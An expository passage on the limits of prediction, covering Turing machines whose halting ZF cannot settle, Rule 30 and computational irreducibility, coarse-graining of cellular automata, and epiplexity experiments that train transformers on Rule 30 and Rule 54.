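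A stronger system can decide some of these machines. One with 372 states halts only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and ZF proves that it runs forever. Adding the consistency of ZF as an axiom settles the 215-state machine in the same way. But the new system also has a machine it can't decide, as does every consistent extension whose axioms a program can list. In November 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) shared news of a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw had already proved that theory consistent, so this machine never halts.

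The reason to believe that the 215-state machine never halts is confidence in ZF, not a calculation of odds like the one for Antihydra. Mathematicians have worked with ZF for about a century without finding a contradiction, and many also think its axioms are true. Anyone who accepts that they are true can infer that they never lead to 0 = 1, and therefore that the machine runs forever. This is a good argument, but it goes beyond what ZF can prove, and someone who uses the axioms without believing them has no reason to accept it.

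Nobody knows whether ZF can decide whether Antihydra halts. A proof that it can't would show that Antihydra never halts, because if Antihydra did halt, writing out its run would give a proof in ZF that it halts.

One can also doubt that such questions always have an answer. In the discussion below Aaronson's *Busy Beaver Updates*, a commenter called dankane argued that this depends on what one means by a whole number. The axioms of arithmetic also fit the number systems with extra, larger numbers that Mercier and colleagues considered, and a machine like this halts in some of them. No list of axioms that a program could produce rules out all of these systems, so on this view "it runs forever" may be neither definitely true nor definitely false when the axioms don't settle it.

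Aaronson replied that people must understand ordinary whole numbers before they can use any axioms, since even checking that a formula is well formed involves those numbers. He added that if there were no fact about whether a machine halts, there might also be no fact about whether a statement is provable, so the doubt would also apply to the notion of proof it started from. He and dankane agreed that what a machine does in a given finite number of steps doesn't depend on the choice of number system. The colour of Rule 30's trillionth centre cell is therefore definite on either view, and only claims about endless runs, such as Antihydra's, are in dispute.

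## 2026: measuring what a bounded observer can predict

Wolfram has suspected since the 1980s that Rule 30's distant centre cells can't be found much faster than by running the rule. More recently, researchers have studied what an observer with limited time can still predict if Wolfram is right.

### Computational irreducibility

Physicists can often predict a system without tracing each step, as when they use a formula to calculate a planet's position a century from now. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, argued that such shortcuts may be the exception. He called a process *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find its outcome is, in effect, to carry out each of its steps. A shortcut, he argued, must use a computation more sophisticated than the process it predicts. No computation is more sophisticated than a universal computer's, because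 a universal computer can carry out any computation, so there is no general shortcut for predicting one.

The argument applies only to methods that work for every starting state, so a universal system could still have particular runs that are easy to predict. The argument also doesn't apply directly to Rule 30, which nobody has proved universal. Wolfram puts Rule 30 in the third of his four classes of cellular automata, which contains those that look random. He expected most rules in that class to be irreducible even if they are not universal, but he did not prove it. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some programs have no fast general shortcut, but nobody has extended it to Rule 30.

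The definition is also loose. Wolfram Science points out that one can always write a new rule that performs several steps at once, but it is more complicated and may save no work. The lookup tables that speed up Rule 30 by a factor of log n presumably save too little to count against irreducibility, but it is less clear how large a saving would count.

Wolfram offered $10,000 for each of three problems, which Silicon UK listed in *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in Rule 30 contest*. The first two are whether the centre column ever becomes periodic and whether black and white occur equally often on average. The third, which makes the question precise, is whether computing the nth centre cell takes at least on the order of n steps. Nobody has proved that it does.

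Even a proof would leave room for a large improvement. A direct run takes about n² updates, so reaching the trillionth cell at a billion updates a second would take 32 million years. A method that needed only n steps would take about 17 minutes at the same speed, though its running time would still be exponential in the number of digits of n.

### Predicting less than every cell

Someone who can't predict every molecule in a gas can still predict its pressure. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for similar coarse descriptions of the 256 rules of Rule 30's type. Their method has four steps:

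1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. For every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, run the rule for N steps and record what the middle block becomes.
3. Choose a way of labelling blocks that gives some different blocks the same label.
4. Check whether the labels of three neighbouring blocks always determine the middle block's label N steps later. If they do, the labels follow a rule of their own, which one can run instead of the original. If not, try other labels or another N.

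Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random, passes this check with blocks of three cells. It makes a cell black if the three cells above it are all black, or if the only black one is on the left or the right. Each block is labelled black if all its cells are black, and white otherwise. Under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can appear only beneath five black cells in a row, so a block is black three steps later only if it and both its neighbours are black now. The labels follow Rule 128, which makes a cell black only if all three cells above it are black. Black regions therefore shrink steadily from both ends, and new ones never form.

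Someone who knows Rule 146 can therefore tell from the starting row whether any later block will be solid black. The answer is usually no. If coin tosses determine the starting row, a given block has only a 1 in 512 chance of being solid black after three steps, and the chance keeps falling after that.

Rule 184 has a more useful coarse description. Its black cells behave like cars on a one-lane road, each moving right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, labelled each pair of cells by how many cars it held (zero, one or two). These labels follow their own rule, which tracks the traffic jams without recording where every car is.

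Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, but some of these descriptions convey almost nothing. For example, Rule 110, which is universal, never produces the sequence 01010. If blocks containing that sequence get one label and all other blocks get another, every block has the same label after the first step. This prediction is correct, but it would not help anyone find out what the system was computing.

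The 16 failures were Rule 30, Rule 45, Rule 106, Rule 154 and the versions of these with left and right or black and white exchanged. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all 65,534 ways to assign two labels to blocks of four cells so that both labels are used. For blocks of five, there are more than four billion ways. They also searched larger blocks by merging two kinds of block and then making whatever further mergers this required. They suspect that with more computing power they would find descriptions of the 16 rules, and argue that almost every cellular automaton has such a description at a large enough scale.

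The method requires the coarse rule never to make a mistake, so it would reject a predictor that is only right more often than chance. A holder who wants a credence can still use such a predictor.

### Two parts of a description

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure predictability in a way that allows for mistakes and for a limit on computing time. They consider programs that assign probabilities to possible data, and score each one by the number of bits needed to describe the data with its help. An outcome to which the program gave probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, so an outcome with probability 1/2 costs one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 costs ten. The text of the program also has to be counted. The best program P for a given time limit is the one that minimises

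length of P + average of log₂(1/P(x))

where x is the data and P(x) is the probability the program gives it. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, and the average cost that remains is its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this much time can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

Suppose the data are 1,000 cells, each black with probability 0.9. A program that gives every cell a 0.5 probability of being black needs 1,000 bits to encode them. One that uses 0.9 needs about 469 bits on average, so it is the better choice unless its text is more than 531 bits longer. For 1,000 coin tosses, no program can do better than assigning 0.5 to each outcome. Coin tosses therefore have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the program that always assigns 0.5 is very short. A strictly alternating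 sequence has little entropy and little epiplexity.

This measure is based on Claude Shannon's older one, which sets no time limit. By Shannon's measure, as in standard probability theory, someone who has the program for Rule 30 has no uncertainty about any later row. With a time limit, their uncertainty about the same row can be as high as one bit per cell.

The new measure works for large collections of data but not for a single cell, because some one-line program prints the cell's colour even if nobody can identify which program does.

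### Short programs with unpredictable outputs

A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a short random input, the *seed*, into a longer output that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Equivalently, no fast program given part of the output can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. One common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key.

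Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any observer limited to polynomial time, the output of such a generator has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. If a secure generator turns 128 random bits into a million, an observer with unlimited time has at most 128 bits of uncertainty about the output, but one with limited time has about a million.

The proof shows that a good predictor could be used to distinguish the generator's outputs from coin tosses. Suppose a fast program gives a probability to every string of n bits. Call a string favoured if its probability is at least 2ᵗ times what coin tosses would give it. The probabilities add up to 1, so at most one string in 2ᵗ can be favoured. If the generator's outputs were favoured noticeably more often than this, checking for favoured strings would quickly distinguish them from coin tosses, which the generator's definition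 rules out. Adding up the possible savings for every t shows that the program can save only about one bit on average, however long the output.

The observer in this theorem knows the generator but not the seed, like Esme with her encrypted table. The theorem therefore does not quite describe a holder, who has both and can run the generator, which is fast by definition.

Another theorem in the same paper comes closer. A *one-way permutation* is a function that is quick to compute and gives a different output for each input, but that no fast program can reverse with more than a negligible chance of success. The function and one of its outputs together logically determine the input. Finzi and colleagues prove that, even for someone who has both, the time-bounded entropy of an n-bit input exceeds any fixed multiple of log n once n is large enough. If a fast program gave the correct input more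 than a negligible probability on average, guessing inputs with those probabilities would reverse the function more often than the definition allows.

So if one-way permutations exist, there are entailed facts about which every fast method of assigning credences must remain very uncertain. The theorem concerns working backwards from an output to its input, and like most results in cryptography, it rests on an unproved assumption. Rule 30 might also be hard to reverse. Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks on eight steps of the rule. The networks learned to predict the later row from the earlier one as well as possible, but remained worse than the theoretical best at recovering the earlier row from the later one.

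### Three rules, 48 steps ahead

To measure the two quantities, Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, on three cellular automata. Each network received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They ran the automaton for 1,000 steps from a random start before taking each input row, so that the row would be typical of the rule. They trained networks of many sizes, with up to nine layers, and estimated how well the best of them could describe 100 million tokens of later rows.

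| Rule | How a cell changes | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | It takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour | Low | Low |
| 30 | It takes its left neighbour's colour, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is black | Close to the maximum | Almost none |
| 54 | It changes colour if at least one neighbour is black | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy because each step moves the whole pattern one place to the right and swaps the colours. After 48 steps the pattern has its original colours and has moved 48 places. The networks learned this quickly. For Rule 30 their predictions stayed no better than coin tosses. For Rule 54 they improved slowly and kept improving with more computing power.

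All three rules are about equally short, so a program's length is a poor guide to how much an observer can learn about its output. Israeli and Goldenfeld reported that Rule 54 reduces to the same trivial coarse rule as Rule 110, but the networks found a great deal of usable structure in Rule 54 that the earlier search had missed.

The result for Rule 30 is weaker evidence of irreducibility than it may seem. Updating 64 cells 48 times takes only 3,072 cell updates, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a millisecond. Finzi and colleagues count about two million operations per token for a network with a million parameters, or more than a hundred million for a row of 64. A short program that applied Rule 30 directly would therefore predict every row perfectly within the same compute budget, so the time-bounded entropy of these rows is close to zero by the strict definition.

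The networks failed because they did not hold the rule and had to learn it from pairs of rows 48 steps apart, without seeing the rows in between. Their failure therefore combines ignorance of which program is running with ignorance of what it outputs. It still suggests that 48 steps of Rule 30 leave no pattern simple enough for this kind of training to find.

### Hidden cells

Another experiment made prediction harder by hiding the first h cells of the starting row, where h ranged from 0 to 5. The networks had to predict the result of four steps of Rule 30 on 32 cells. They predicted the output one cell at a time and could use earlier output cells to predict later ones.

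With five hidden cells there are 32 possible starting rows. A good predictor can work out what each would produce and rule out those that conflict with the output so far. The networks eventually reached the best possible score, with h bits of uncertainty for the whole row. The computing power they needed grew exponentially with h, as it would if they tested every candidate, though the experiment did not establish that they did. Their estimated epiplexity also rose as more cells were hidden.

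The program that produced the data applied the rule and deleted some cells, so it never had to test candidates. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, in which the author can choose the murderer at the start, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to infer it from the clues.

They found the same effect in an experiment where the inference was easier. Each of eight symbols had its own probabilities for which symbol would come next, and the networks saw only some of these probabilities. The networks learned to use the ones they had and to estimate the others from the sequence so far. Epiplexity was higher when some of the probabilities were hidden than when all or none were, because the networks needed both methods only in that case.

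### Predictors longer than the program

In both experiments, part of what produced the data was hidden from the networks. A holder has all of it, but may not have time to run it. Finzi and colleagues discuss this case under the heading of emergence. Their main example is the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton whose rule fits in a sentence. Its patterns include blocks that stay still and *gliders* that travel across the grid. An observer with plenty of time can predict a distant state by applying the rule repeatedly. An observer with less time can predict better by learning to recognise these objects, and learning how fast they move and what happens when they collide, than by only applying the rule. A program that contains this information is much longer than the rule.

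Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on Rule 54, which also has gliders. Some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly. Others worked towards it in 16 stages, predicting every fourth row along the way. With little computing power, the direct networks predicted better. Their epiplexity rose with more computing power, probably because they were learning more kinds of glider and collision. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, the 16-stage networks suddenly predicted better, and the estimated epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned to apply the rule itself. Networks that worked in two, four or eight stages did no better than the direct ones, probably because each stage was still too long.

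Someone who has Rule 54 already has the best predictor, provided they have enough time to run it. With less time, the best predictor may be a longer program about gliders and collisions. Everything in that program follows from the rule, but the holder still has to discover it, by studying the rule or by running it many times and looking for patterns.

Chess is similar. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program could play perfectly by searching every line of play, but the search would take far too long. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, uses a neural network with tens of millions of parameters. It started with only the rules and a short learning procedure, so whatever those parameters contain about good play came from computation.

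Not every program has a long predictor. For distant centre cells of Rule 30, the best known fast predictor always outputs 0.5, and it is shorter than the rule. Someone who has Rule 30 and looks for something like gliders might find nothing.

### Estimates and proofs

Finzi and colleagues' figures for epiplexity are estimates of how much information a network absorbed in training, since counting all its parameters would greatly overstate what it learned. The simpler of their two methods takes the network's prediction error on each item when that item first appears in training, subtracts the error the fully trained network would make on it, and adds up the differences. A network that never improves scores nearly zero, and so does one that learns the whole pattern almost at once. The other method describes the network by the steps needed to train a copy of it from an earlier network's predictions.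 It is more rigorous but typically two to ten times slower. The simpler method usually gives a figure several times larger, although the two mostly rank data in the same order.

Both methods consider only neural networks trained in a particular way, while the definition covers every program that meets the time limit. Finzi and colleagues think this restriction rarely changes which of two datasets ranks higher. But it matters for Rule 30, where the short program that the networks missed would have removed nearly all the measured entropy.

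The proofs establish much less than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. For a trillion bits, the base-2 logarithm is only about 40. The program that generates the data in this proof also contains a secret key far longer than this lower bound, so the theorem doesn't show that a predictor ever has to be longer than the generating program.

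They conjecture that it does, and that the difference can exceed any fixed number of bits, even when the predictor has more time than the generating program. Their reason is that there is probably no general fast way to work backwards from data to the hidden choices behind them, so each problem may need its own methods. The conjecture is about observers who don't know the program's starting state (the seed), because an observer who knew it and had that much time could run the program.

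The case of someone who has the program needs a different claim, that an observer who knows the starting state but lacks the time to run the program needs a longer predictor than an observer with enough time. Finzi and colleagues use this claim to define emergence. The difference in length between the two observers' predictors must stay bounded when they predict a single step, but grow without limit as they predict many steps of larger and larger systems. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that any system, including the Game of Life, meets this definition. Their evidence that one does comes from the networks trained on Rule 54.
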